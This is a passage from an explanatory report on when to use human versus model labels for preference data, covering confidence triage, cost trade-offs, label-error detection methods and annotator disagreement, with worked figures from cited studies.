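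JABER tracks together whether a label is right and whether a shared bias is making it look right. After each check, it accepts the label, asks for another check, gets a fresh label, sends the item for a final ruling or leaves it unresolved. It picks the option with the lowest expected cost, taking into account the actions still available afterwards. In tests where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, it reduced the total cost of errors and checks by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. The saving is modest, but the reasoning applies to any panel of judges. Once they share a bias, money is better spent on a different kind of evidence than on another check of the same kind.

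### An example with 1,918 sentences

The clearest test of triage is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users and asked whether each was accurate. The gold label was the majority view of three people trained in fact-checking. The AI rater was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model trained to search the web and weigh the evidence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, dropped outputs in the wrong format, and took the majority answer. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that answer.

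The other raters were 475 people from the online platform Prolific, whom the team had not selected for fact-checking skill. They worked without AI help. A single rater was right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of several raters was right 80.6% of the time. The model was right 87.7% of the time, so on average it was more accurate than the people.

The researchers then gave people the 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was 0.62 or less. On those, the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. With people's labels on the 280 and the model's on the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%. The published percentages are enough to work out roughly where the errors were:

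| Model's confidence | Sentences | Model's errors | People's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or less | 280 | 111 | 80 |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 125 | 292 |
| All | 1,918 | 236 | 372 |

Triage leaves about 205 errors, of which people made 80 (top row) and the model made 125 (middle row). That is 31 fewer than the 236 the model makes alone, a reduction of 13%. About 61% of the remaining errors are in labels that nobody checked. Giving those sentences to the same people would not have helped, because they would have made more than twice as many errors on them as the model. As the cut-off rises, people receive more sentences that the model labels better than they do. At a cut-off of about 0.74, which would have sent people roughly 600 sentences, triage did no better than the model alone.

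Both assumptions hold here. The model's confidence identified a group of items on which it was weak, and people did better on that group. Jain and colleagues explain that this was possible because the model's confidence was fairly well calibrated and people's accuracy fell less than the model's on sentences that were hard for the model. But the researchers chose the 0.62 cut-off because it gave some of the best results on these same 1,918 sentences, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones.

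The gain was also expensive, because removing about 30 errors from the 280 sentences took about 1,540 ratings, or about 5.5 for each majority vote. Asking people added 10.8 points of accuracy, so under the cost rule it is worthwhile only if a wrong label costs more than 5.5 / 0.108, or about 51 times as much as one rating. Participants made about 25 ratings an hour, so if they were paid $15 an hour (an assumed figure), an error would have to cost more than about $30. This estimate leaves out the ratings that the team collected but did not use. Participants gave 42 ratings each on average, and counting all of them would nearly double the figure.

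Most of the money went on ratings after the first one for each sentence. In a second round with different groups of raters, single ratings of the same 280 sentences were right 67.3% of the time without AI help. At that accuracy, one rating per sentence would add 6.8 points over the model and break even if removing an error is worth about 15 ratings. The other 4.5 ratings per sentence add only 4 points more, at about 112 ratings per error removed. The comparison is rough because the raters differed, but it suggests that a developer should decide whether each extra rating is worth buying instead of setting a fixed number per item.

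Practice also reduced the number of ratings needed. In a later round, when the pool of raters had more experience, triage with the same cut-off reached 90.3% with about 3.6 ratings per sentence. This implies people were right on about 78% of the 280 sentences, and lowers the break-even point to about 20 ratings. A cut-off that suits new annotators may therefore send too few items to experienced ones. The researchers also tested ways of helping the raters with AI, which the section "What a person adds when checking a model's label" discusses.

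### Setting a cut-off to meet an error limit

A developer who can't estimate what an error would cost can set a limit on the error rate instead. HyPAC, the system built by Zeng and colleagues, does this with two cut-offs on a model's uncertainty. A fast model labels the items with the lowest uncertainty, a slower reasoning model labels the middle group, and people label the rest.

To choose the cut-offs, the developer first collects human labels for a random sample. For each possible pair of cut-offs, HyPAC estimates the error rate on the sample and adds a margin for bad luck in the sampling:

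$$\text{upper bound} = \hat{R} + 1.645\,\frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the estimated error rate, $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the individual errors and $m$ is the sample size. HyPAC then picks the cheapest pair of cut-offs whose upper bound is within the limit. The true error rate should then stay within the limit with 95% probability. For example, if 40 out of 1,000 sampled labels are wrong, the observed error rate is 4% but the upper bound is 5.02%, so those cut-offs would just fail a 5% limit.

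On five benchmarks with a 5% limit, the average error stayed between 3.3% and 4.5%, and the method saved between 46% and 86% of the cost of having people label everything. Zeng and colleagues calculated these savings by setting the price of a human label equal to the price of the longest answer the model could produce, rather than using real wages. CoAnnotating, an earlier method without this method's error guarantee, went over the limit even after the researchers tuned it to the same target.

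The guarantee depends on treating every human label as correct. That is reasonable for the mathematics and programming problems in the test, which have known answers. But if people are right only 71.3% of the time on the items they receive, as in the Google DeepMind study, the calculation leaves out their errors. The limit also applies to the average, so a dataset could meet a 5% limit and still have most of its errors in one small group of items, such as those on a single medical topic.

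### Learning which prompts gain from people

A different approach is to look for the mix of human and model labels that produces the best reward model, without judging whether each label is right. Miranda and colleagues do this with their router, HyPER. They started with MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 pairs, each labeled by both people and GPT-4. They built many versions of the dataset, taking some labels from people and the rest from GPT-4, and trained a reward model on each version.

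For each mix of human and AI labels, the researchers counted how many of the items sent to people had each feature, such as a long prompt or two very similar responses. They then fitted a quadratic regression, a simple statistical formula, to predict from these counts how well a reward model trained on the mix would score on RewardBench, a standard test. They can use the formula to assess a new mix without training a reward model on it. HyPER simulates many mixes and chooses the one with the highest predicted score.

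The chosen mixes beat all-human and all-model labels by 7–13% on RewardBench. On MultiPref, a mix with about 37% human labels did better than all-human labels. When the team used the reward models to pick the best of several answers on other benchmarks, the advantage was 2–3%.

Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex. Miranda and colleagues suggest that simple prompts may not need a person, and that very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for models. This fits the cost rule, which says the case for asking a person depends on how much better they would do than the model. A router that sent the most difficult prompts to people would spend much of its budget on prompts where people have little advantage.

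HyPER needs a starting dataset in which every item has both a human and an AI label, so the first project saves nothing. The researchers found that the formula also worked on other preference datasets, so the cost of the starting dataset can be spread over several projects. The router is also optimized for a high score on RewardBench, so it is unlikely to assign many human labels to kinds of prompts that the test under-represents.

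### Reading likely errors off the reward model

RLTHF, the method behind the estimate that people need to label only 6–7% of a dataset, uses the reward-model margin. GPT-4o labels each pair first, by choosing one response and rejecting the other. Xu and colleagues then subtract the reward model's score for the rejected response from its score for the chosen one. Sorting the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest gives a falling curve. At the left end, the reward model scores GPT-4o's choice much higher than the other response, and at the right end it scores the other response higher.

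RLTHF uses three points on the curve to decide what happens to each pair. The "elbow" and the "knee" are where the slope changes sharply. Labels to the left of the elbow are mostly right, and labels to the right of the knee are much less reliable. The "reflection point" is where the margin is the exact negative of the margin at the elbow, so if the elbow is at +2, the reflection point is at −2. Beyond the reflection point, the reward model disagrees with GPT-4o's labels as strongly as it agrees with those before the elbow. RLTHF reverses the labels beyond the reflection point without human review, and people start labelling at that point.

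Each human label appears four times in the next reward model's training data, so that the many model labels don't outweigh it. The method also leaves out some of the pairs before the knee, up to 60% at first and fewer in later rounds. The researchers run this process on a random quarter of the dataset. People label 4% of that quarter in each round, or 1% of the full dataset. After six rounds on HH-RLHF, or about 9,700 human labels, the last reward model labels the whole dataset.

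On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate. Accuracy rose to 89.6% after people labelled 6% of the pairs, and a reward model trained on the relabelled dataset reached 91.8%. On the summary dataset, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people labelled 7% of the pairs, and the reward model reached 89.6%. Giving people the same number of randomly chosen pairs improved accuracy only marginally. In a separate test that started from GPT-4o mini, five rounds without human labels left accuracy on HH-RLHF almost unchanged, at 75.7%. Five rounds with human labels, but without repeating them or leaving out weaker pairs, reached 75.8%. The full method reached 87.7%, so its success depended on how it used the human labels as well as which pairs it sent to people.

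The claim of full human quality looks weaker given how the researchers made their reference labels. Nobody labelled anything new for the experiment. When RLTHF selected an item for human labelling, it received a label derived from the public dataset. Xu and colleagues had first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that it scored negatively, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summary dataset. They treated the resulting labels as correct in every experiment.

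After this step, every reference label matches the reward model's choice. The "human" standard is therefore a model's summary of human labels, and it differs from the annotators' choices on a quarter or a fifth of the pairs. It is probably easier for another reward model to match than real annotators' labels. If the test labels changed at the same rate as the others, 91.8% agreement with the reference would mean between 67% and 83% agreement with the original annotators on HH-RLHF, or about 71% if the mismatches were spread evenly.

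The researchers had good reason to reverse labels. The low agreement between HH-RLHF's annotators suggests that many of its labels are doubtful, and a model trained on the altered labels beat a common baseline in 55.7% of comparisons, against 51.0% for a model trained on the originals. On the summary dataset, the difference was only 60.2% to 59.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons, so they can't show that people would also prefer the altered labels.

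The more serious problem, as Xu and colleagues explain, is that annotators' mistakes are mixed in with the hard pairs that RLTHF sends to people, and would carry over into later rounds. Reversing the labels removed much of this problem from the experiment, but a company using RLTHF with its own staff would still have it. Repeating each human label four times would also give a mistake four times the weight.

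The experiment implicitly assumed that people are right on the items that are hard for the model. It does show that margins are far better than chance at finding pairs where a correct label would help. The 6–7% figure is an estimate for a developer whose annotators are almost never wrong.

### Asking a stronger model first

A person is not the only alternative to a weak label. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, sent doubtful pairs from a small, fast reward model to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers. (This is a different team from the one behind RLTHF.)

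A reward model can be uncertain because it has seen few similar pairs, or because people disagree about such pairs. The researchers send a pair to a stronger judge only when the uncertainty comes from a lack of similar training data. The stronger judge may know more about unfamiliar material, but they don't expect it to help much when human preferences are mixed. The same distinction matters when deciding whether to send a pair to a person, because one more opinion won't settle a question on which people disagree.

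On RM-Bench, a test in which misleading style makes the better response hard to identify, the reward model alone was right on 68.0% of pairs. Sending the most uncertain 44% to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 81.9%, while sending the same number chosen at random raised it to 77.1%. DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 88.1%. On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%, and DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 92.3%.

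The gains depended heavily on the subject. DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.7% on the mathematics pairs in RM-Bench, compared with 59.5% for the reward model, but on the safety pairs they scored 92.0% and 91.2%. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than the reward model on the ordinary chat pairs in RewardBench. A strong model is most useful as a second opinion on questions that have an answer to work out.

Because a model's label costs so little, the cost rule favours asking a stronger model even when it would add only a point or two of accuracy. It is then worth asking people only about items they would label more accurately than the stronger model, and there are fewer of these items as models improve. The rater in the Google DeepMind study used a model from 2024. If a newer model were right on more of the 280 sentences than the people were (71.3%), giving those sentences to the same people would make the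 labels less accurate.

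## Finding labels that are probably wrong

Once a dataset is labelled, a developer can use models again to look for wrong labels. In the running example, 93,000 pairs have only a model's label, and at an error rate of 3%, 2,790 of those labels are wrong. A second pass that caught most of them cheaply would strongly support the fifth premise, that the errors which get through are few or harmless.

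### Ways to flag a label

The simplest method is to have an LLM judge score both responses and flag the pair if the rejected response scores higher. Yeh and Li (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *Clean First, Align Later*. They put the cost at about $350 for the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF.

A reward model can also help find wrong labels. A small or negative margin between its scores for the chosen and rejected responses is evidence against the label. Developers often train this reward model on the same dataset they want to check. That can work if the errors are scattered, because correct labels on similar pairs outweigh them, but if the errors are all biased in the same direction, the reward model learns them too. Yeh and Li averaged the margins from eight reward models with different random seeds and flagged the 10% to 40% of pairs with the smallest margins.

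Having several models vote reduces the reliance on any one of them. Yeh and Li flagged a pair when more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected response higher. A stricter version required all six to do so.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can help find wrong labels using the pattern of answers from many models. If the best models keep getting a question "wrong" while the weakest get it "right", the label is probably wrong.

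### Why precision depends on the error rate

A detector's precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. It depends on how many labels were wrong to begin with, which the developer usually doesn't know. Suppose a detector catches 70% of wrong labels and mistakenly flags 10% of right ones. In a dataset of 100,000 labels, the results are:

| | 20% of labels wrong | 5% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
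| Wrong labels flagged | 14,000 | 3,500 |
| Right labels flagged | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Precision | 64% | 27% |
| Wrong labels after flipping every flag | 14,000 (was 20,000) | 11,000 (was 5,000) |
| Wrong labels after deleting every flagged pair | 6,000 of 78,000 (7.7%) | 1,500 of 87,000 (1.7%) |

Flipping reduces the number of errors only if precision is above 50%. In the cleaner dataset, flipping more than doubles the errors. Deleting lowers the error rate in both cases, but in the cleaner dataset the developer throws away 9,500 good labels to remove 3,500 bad ones.

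The developer could instead send the flagged pairs to people to check. This detector would flag 10,974 of the 93,000 auto-accepted pairs, and 1,953 of those would be real errors, a precision of 18%. At $5 a label, checking them would cost about $55,000, or $28 for each error found if the checkers are always right. The total is more than the $35,000 the developer originally spent on human labels.

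### Deleting and flipping compared

Yeh and Li tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets: HH-RLHF, HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset that people and models labelled together. They trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A reward model that had taken no part in the cleaning then scored the trained model's answers. These are the average scores when the majority vote chose the flags:

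| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs deleted | Flagged labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Deleting the pairs flagged by majority vote gave the highest score of all 13 methods on every dataset. Yeh and Li tried both treatments with five ways of flagging, and deletion scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

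Many flagged pairs have no correct label to restore. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged pairs from HelpSteer2, they found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Both responses to such a prompt tend to be generic or made up. Some of the other flagged pairs already had correct labels, so flipping them added errors.

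But a higher score after cleaning doesn't prove that the flagged labels were wrong. One of the 13 methods doesn't use the labels. It keeps only about 6,000 prompts that cover a wide range of topics. On three of the four datasets it achieved between 40% and 60% of the gain from majority-vote deletion, but it lowered the score on UltraFeedback. Some of the benefit of cleaning may therefore come from better prompts.

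The study also lacks the two numbers needed for the precision calculation, the share of errors each method caught and the number of good labels it flagged. Yeh and Li could not measure either one because, as they acknowledge, nobody has a set of correct answers for these datasets.

### An audit with 114 models

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied the answer-key idea to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, with 114 models in the role of the pupils. Four of the benchmarks test judges and reward models on preferences, and the other three contain factual multiple-choice questions. The probability that model $m$ agrees with the label on item $i$ is

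$$P_{im} = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

$\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Very weak models agree with the label at rate $c_i$ and very strong ones at rate $d_i$, which should be close to 1 if the label is right.

To test a label, Land and Bikel fit the curve twice, once with $d_i = 1$, so that agreement with the label rises with ability, and once with $d_i = 0$, so that it falls. With $c_i = 0.5$ and $d_i = 0$, for example, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty agrees with the label 25% of the time, and the strongest models almost never do. The method flags the label if the falling curve fits the models' answers better.

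After the researchers removed ties and items on which all the language models agreed, 19,164 items remained. The method flagged 874 of them, of which 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer. Precision in the top 200 was 95%, excluding items with no single best answer. Some errors were obvious. In one pair, the response labelled as better says that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. Many other errors came from mechanical labelling rules, or from older datasets whose mistakes nobody had rechecked.

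The mathematics adds less than one might expect, because most of the information is in how many strong models reject a label. Counting rejections by the ten strongest models alone gave a precision of 91.5% in the top 200.

The 95% is also based on a model's judgment, since GPT-5.4 judged which labels were wrong after reading arguments from up to three models on each side. Land and Bikel note that its judgments are not independent of the disagreement they are supposed to check. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel hardly changed the ranking, but that can't rule out a mistake that all the strong models share. The researchers reviewed the top flags themselves and found that GPT-5.4 caught many real failures but sometimes upheld a label on an item that was a matter of taste.

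GPQA Diamond provides the closest thing to an independent check. Experts wrote its graduate-level science questions, and two other experts had to answer each one correctly. The method flagged 6 of its 165 questions, or 3.6%, not far below the 4.6% it flagged overall. Only one of the six was in the top 200. If the experts are right, all six are false alarms. These seem to occur because weak models guess while strong ones give the same plausible wrong answer, which produces the same falling curve as a bad label. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not to change its label.

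The method needs a large panel of models. Precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. Results from many models already exist for benchmarks, but usually not for a developer's own training pairs.

### The audit of HH-RLHF

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) looks for labels that conflict with the labels on similar pairs. For each pair, the system finds the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, estimates the probability of the annotator's choice, first without examples and then with one of the similar pairs and its label. If these examples make the annotator's choice much less likely, the label conflicts with those on similar pairs. A large increase is also suspicious, because it tends to occur when the model initially gave the choice a very low probability. The system flags the most extreme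 5% of pairs and gives each one to a stronger model, along with the similar pair that contradicts it most. The stronger model then decides whether either label is wrong.

On the test set of HH-RLHF, the system flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors. In one of them, a user who has had a few drinks asks about driving. The annotator chose the response that suggests trying to drive as a test. The rejected response advises against driving if the user feels drunk and suggests taking the bus or an Uber.

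Few cases are that clear. Song and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. The models differed mainly in their threshold for calling a label wrong. The number of errors found in the same 450 flags varies fivefold depending on how strict the standard is.

Gemini marked 31.5% of the flagged labels as wrong, compared with 18.4% of labels chosen at random. If the second rate holds for the whole test set, Gemini would mark about 1,570 of its labels as wrong, and the 191 confirmed errors are only about 12% of those. The system is therefore useful for deciding which labels to check first, but correcting only the errors found this way would leave most of them in the dataset.

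### Whether cleaning only moves data towards a model's opinion

Every method described so far treats disagreement with a model as evidence of error. This is circular if "wrong" just means "a model disagrees". Correcting the labels then moves the data towards that model's judgments, and similar models will rate the result more highly. RLTHF reversed its reference labels wherever a reward model disagreed, so those labels are open to this objection.

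Published estimates of how often people mislabel can count labels that a program flagged but no person confirmed to be wrong. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate noise rates of 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP, another large set of human preferences. They ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels in conflict with a classifier's predictions, and divided the number of flags by the number of samples.

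The way Pan and colleagues counted samples probably inflates the HH-RLHF figure further. They list 321,600 samples for that dataset, exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, so Cleanlab seems to have classified each response separately as good or bad. But an HH-RLHF label records only which of two responses is better. When both are good, the annotator still has to reject one, and a classifier given only the rejected response may reasonably rate it as good. Cleanlab would then flag the label even though the annotator made no mistake.

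Their other figures fit this explanation. On three datasets in which each response has its own rating, including the human-labelled HelpSteer, Cleanlab flagged between 1.4% and 6.1% of samples. Both high figures come from datasets of comparisons, so they may reflect the format of the data more than the carelessness of annotators.

Estimates of the share of wrong labels in HH-RLHF alone are 15% (Gemini, on random training pairs), 25% (RLTHF's reward model) and 39% (Cleanlab). The detector in the example above would have a precision of 55% at the lowest estimate and 82% at the highest.

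The usual reply to the circularity objection is that cleaned data train better models, which wouldn't happen if cleaning merely swapped one opinion for another. The strength of this reply depends on how the models are scored. Yeh and Li scored theirs with several reward models and with GPT-4o, which was also the judge in one of their cleaning methods. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench share a base model or have very similar training data, and Yeh and Li picked their six voters from that leaderboard. The models that choose the data and the models that score the result may therefore favor similar responses. Yeh and Li checked GPT-4o's verdicts against human ones and found high agreement, but on only 50 items from one dataset.

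The Skywork team also tested flipping, with a better standard of comparison. It took pairs from the 14 million it had discarded, flipped their labels, and added them to the 26 million it had kept. The reward model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6 on seven benchmarks, which have their own labels, some based on checkable answers. On a benchmark of verifiable correctness, the score rose from 83.4 to 87.2, which a shared preference in style can't easily explain. Flipping probably worked better here than in most of Yeh and Li's tests because the team had used human-verified labels to help choose which pairs to discard.

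But Land and Bikel's audit, which covers four of the seven benchmarks, gives a reason to be careful with Skywork's scores. On the preference items, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with 78% of the labels that the audit flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for other reward models. A model that had only got better at recognising good answers should agree with wrong labels less often than other models. Skywork's training data, which came from public preference datasets, may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or the team's choices may have favoured models that did well on them. Land and Bikel say the agreement doesn't prove either explanation, and the answers alone can't distinguish between them.

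Song and colleagues provide the best answer to the objection that the corrections are only a model's opinion, because they also tested on the original human labels. They trained Qwen3.5-9B from scratch on HH-RLHF, with and without corrections that moved the data towards Gemini's judgments. If the objection were right, the corrections should have made the trained model worse at predicting what human annotators chose. Instead, its accuracy on the unaltered test set rose from 68.45% to 68.96%.

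That is only about 44 more pairs out of 8,535, from one training run per version. Deleting every flagged pair without consulting Gemini gave 68.79%. The researchers also report a larger gain of 3.5 points on test labels that Gemini had reversed, but this is only five pairs out of 142, and Gemini's labels were counted as correct. Some of the flagged labels are probably wrong, and correcting them seems to help a little.

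### How much harm the missed errors do

If flagging misses most errors, the fifth premise depends on the missed errors being harmless. Wu tested this by swapping labels in HH-RLHF, training two reward models on the result, and testing them on unaltered pairs. The average reward margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for the 86-million-parameter model and 32.6% for the 2-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was less sensitive, falling by only 0.9 points when 10% of labels were swapped.

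The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. Suppose people prefer response A with probability $p$, and someone swaps a share $s$ of the labels at random. The share of labels favouring A becomes

$$p' = p(1-s) + (1-p)s = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2s)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as fewer than half the labels are swapped, $p'$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$. A reward model with enough data still ranks the responses correctly, but with a smaller gap between their scores. If $p$ is 0.9, swapping 20% of labels makes $p'$ 0.74, and the score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

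Smaller gaps matter because developers use the scores to choose or train on responses. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and let each reward model pick its favourite. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and at 50% they did not improve on it at all. The damaged reward models nevertheless gave their picks higher and higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady progress. (The measure of quality here was the reward model trained on the original labels, so this test is not free of circularity either.)

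Random errors can also strengthen a bias. The correlation between a response's length and its score from the reward model rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. The model relied more on length as the labels became less informative.

The most worrying result is that the damage depends on which labels are wrong. Wu swapped 30% of the labels in two other ways, choosing either the pairs with the widest margins (clear pairs) or those with the narrowest (close pairs). Swapping the clear pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed it. Wu attributes this to close pairs supplying most of what a reward model learns. That holds for correct labels, but a wrong label pushes the scores harder on a clear pair than on a close one, as in the Lucifer example, so the experiment doesn't settle why wrong labels on clear pairs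 did so little harm.

On this evidence, 2,790 errors among 93,000 labels would matter little if they were random. A model's errors follow patterns, and they are more likely on close pairs, where judges are least consistent. Flagging can make the pattern worse. Suppose half of the 2,790 errors come from a preference for a certain style, and the flagging model shares that preference, so it catches only 10% of them. If it catches 70% of the others, it finds 1,116 errors in all and leaves 1,674. Style errors, which push the reward model in the same direction, have then risen from half of all errors to three-quarters, even though the dataset has fewer errors overall.

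Statistical tests can reveal damage that doesn't show up in accuracy. Wu detected even the 10% swaps by comparing groups of reward models, and detected swaps of 20% or more with a test on a single model. Wu points out that these tests require either several trained models or a reference set known to be clean, and that developers usually have neither.

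## Judgments on which people disagree

Triage and error flagging treat a label as either right or wrong. On many preference pairs, though, careful people choose different responses, and there may be no right label. These pairs are a problem for the third premise, that people do better than the model on the items left for them.

### Hard, ambiguous and contested items

A hard item has a right answer that is difficult to find. *Diverging Preferences* includes a pair of responses that divided annotators, in which the user had asked for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One response offers the sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. Many annotators would miss this mistake, but a mathematician would catch it and settle the disagreement.

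An item is ambiguous when its prompt or guideline is unclear. For example, a user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). In one response, the model introduces itself as a server and describes its strengths. In the other, it prints the program's command prompt and waits for input. Both fit a reasonable reading of the request, and a guideline specifying which reading to assume would resolve the disagreement.

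On a contested item, people who understand the question still disagree because they differ in values or taste. For example, suppose a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response calls physical discipline unacceptable, and the other lists some methods. A vet could explain what each method does to the animal, but that wouldn't settle what an owner may do to it. Someone entitled to make that decision has to choose the label ("What human sign-off is for" discusses who that is).

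Annotators can also disagree because somebody was careless or because the item lacks information. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a post containing a reclaimed slur, an insult that the group it targets has adopted for its own use. Whether the post is hate speech depends on who wrote it, and no guideline can supply that information. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, warn that managers often blame all low agreement on carelessness. They cite a study in which managers rejected the work of many annotators and refused to pay them, when unclear tasks were the more likely cause of the low agreement.

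One inexpensive check is to give people the same items again some weeks later. If they repeat their own answers but differ from each other, carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report it, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research.

*Diverging Preferences* found substantial disagreement on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. The most common cause was response length, which contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Unclear prompts contributed to 20% and 22%. Errors in a response contributed to 14% and 24%, so a specialist could settle perhaps a quarter of these disagreements at most. Sorting the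 pairs also required judgment, and agreement between the researchers had a kappa of just under 0.6.

Clearer instructions can remove a lot of disagreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean labelled 100 texts from a political science study, then added explicit rules for mixed cases to the guideline and labelled the texts again. Their agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. They had written the new rules themselves and had already seen the texts, so other annotators might have gained less. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, many apparent disagreements disappeared once annotators had corrected their errors and marked the cases where both answers were right. Most of the rest came from different but valid readings of the comment.

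It can be hard to tell ambiguous items from contested ones. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. Some raters misread the task and marked a harmless reply as unsafe because the user's message was harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. The guideline did not cover that case, so the item looks ambiguous, but whoever adds a rule for it has to decide whether those raters are right.

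### A population that splits 60 to 40

Suppose that 60% of the people a developer might hire prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, and that all of them are careful. The developer hires a panel at random and takes the majority vote. A panel of five picks A with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.68$$

Larger panels do better, but slowly:

| Panel size | Majority vote picks A | Panel is unanimous |
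|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | – |
| 3 | 65% | 28% |
| 5 | 68% | 9% |
| 25 | 85% | almost never |
| 101 | 98% | almost never |

If the developer counts the population's majority as the right answer, about a third of the labels from panels of five look like errors, even though nobody made a mistake. Two such panels would give different labels 43% of the time. Some of the "wrong" labels in the noise estimates for HH-RLHF probably come from this kind of disagreement (see "Finding labels that are probably wrong"). At $5 a label, a panel costs $20 more than one person and matches the majority 8 percentage points more often.

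If 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, a model that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree only 52% of the time, so the model's choice predicts a person's choice better than another person's does. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) use the same split in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* to point out that a model giving the majority label with 100% confidence has zero calibration error, because the majority label is its prediction target. Triage by confidence would accept that label, and the dataset would not show that 40% of people disagree with it.

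The reward model then overestimates how much better A is. With the Bradley-Terry formula and plenty of similar pairs, training on each person's own label leads to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Training on the majority votes of five-person panels nearly doubles the gap, to 0.77. If a model labels all such pairs for the majority side, the labels are the same as if everyone agreed, and training keeps pushing the scores apart without limit.

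### Whether models notice a split

Most of the evidence on preference pairs is discouraging. *Diverging Preferences* gave an LLM judge pairs from MultiPref and allowed it to declare a tie. The judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%, a modest difference in the right direction.

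Reward models were no better at identifying pairs on which people disagree. When the researchers treated a small gap between a pair's two scores as a sign of disagreement, the AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. This held even for reward models trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's.

The judge also tended to favor the same side when annotators disagreed. In disputes about whether a model should have complied with a request, it chose the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. In another test, on unclear prompts, it scored responses that covered several readings 8.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for responses that asked the user what they meant. A developer who automatically accepts such labels adopts a policy on refusals and clarifying questions without anyone having chosen it.

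Ni and colleagues asked models what share of annotators would give a certain label. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The DeepSeek-R1 models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which means practice on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The labels covered hate speech, emotions in online comments, and the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2.

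On items where at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models came closer to the real split than their ordinary counterparts in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the results were mixed. Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases where the two kinds of model gave different predictions. In 34 of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the guideline and treated everyone as applying it the same way, while the ordinary model's output took into account how people's backgrounds differ.

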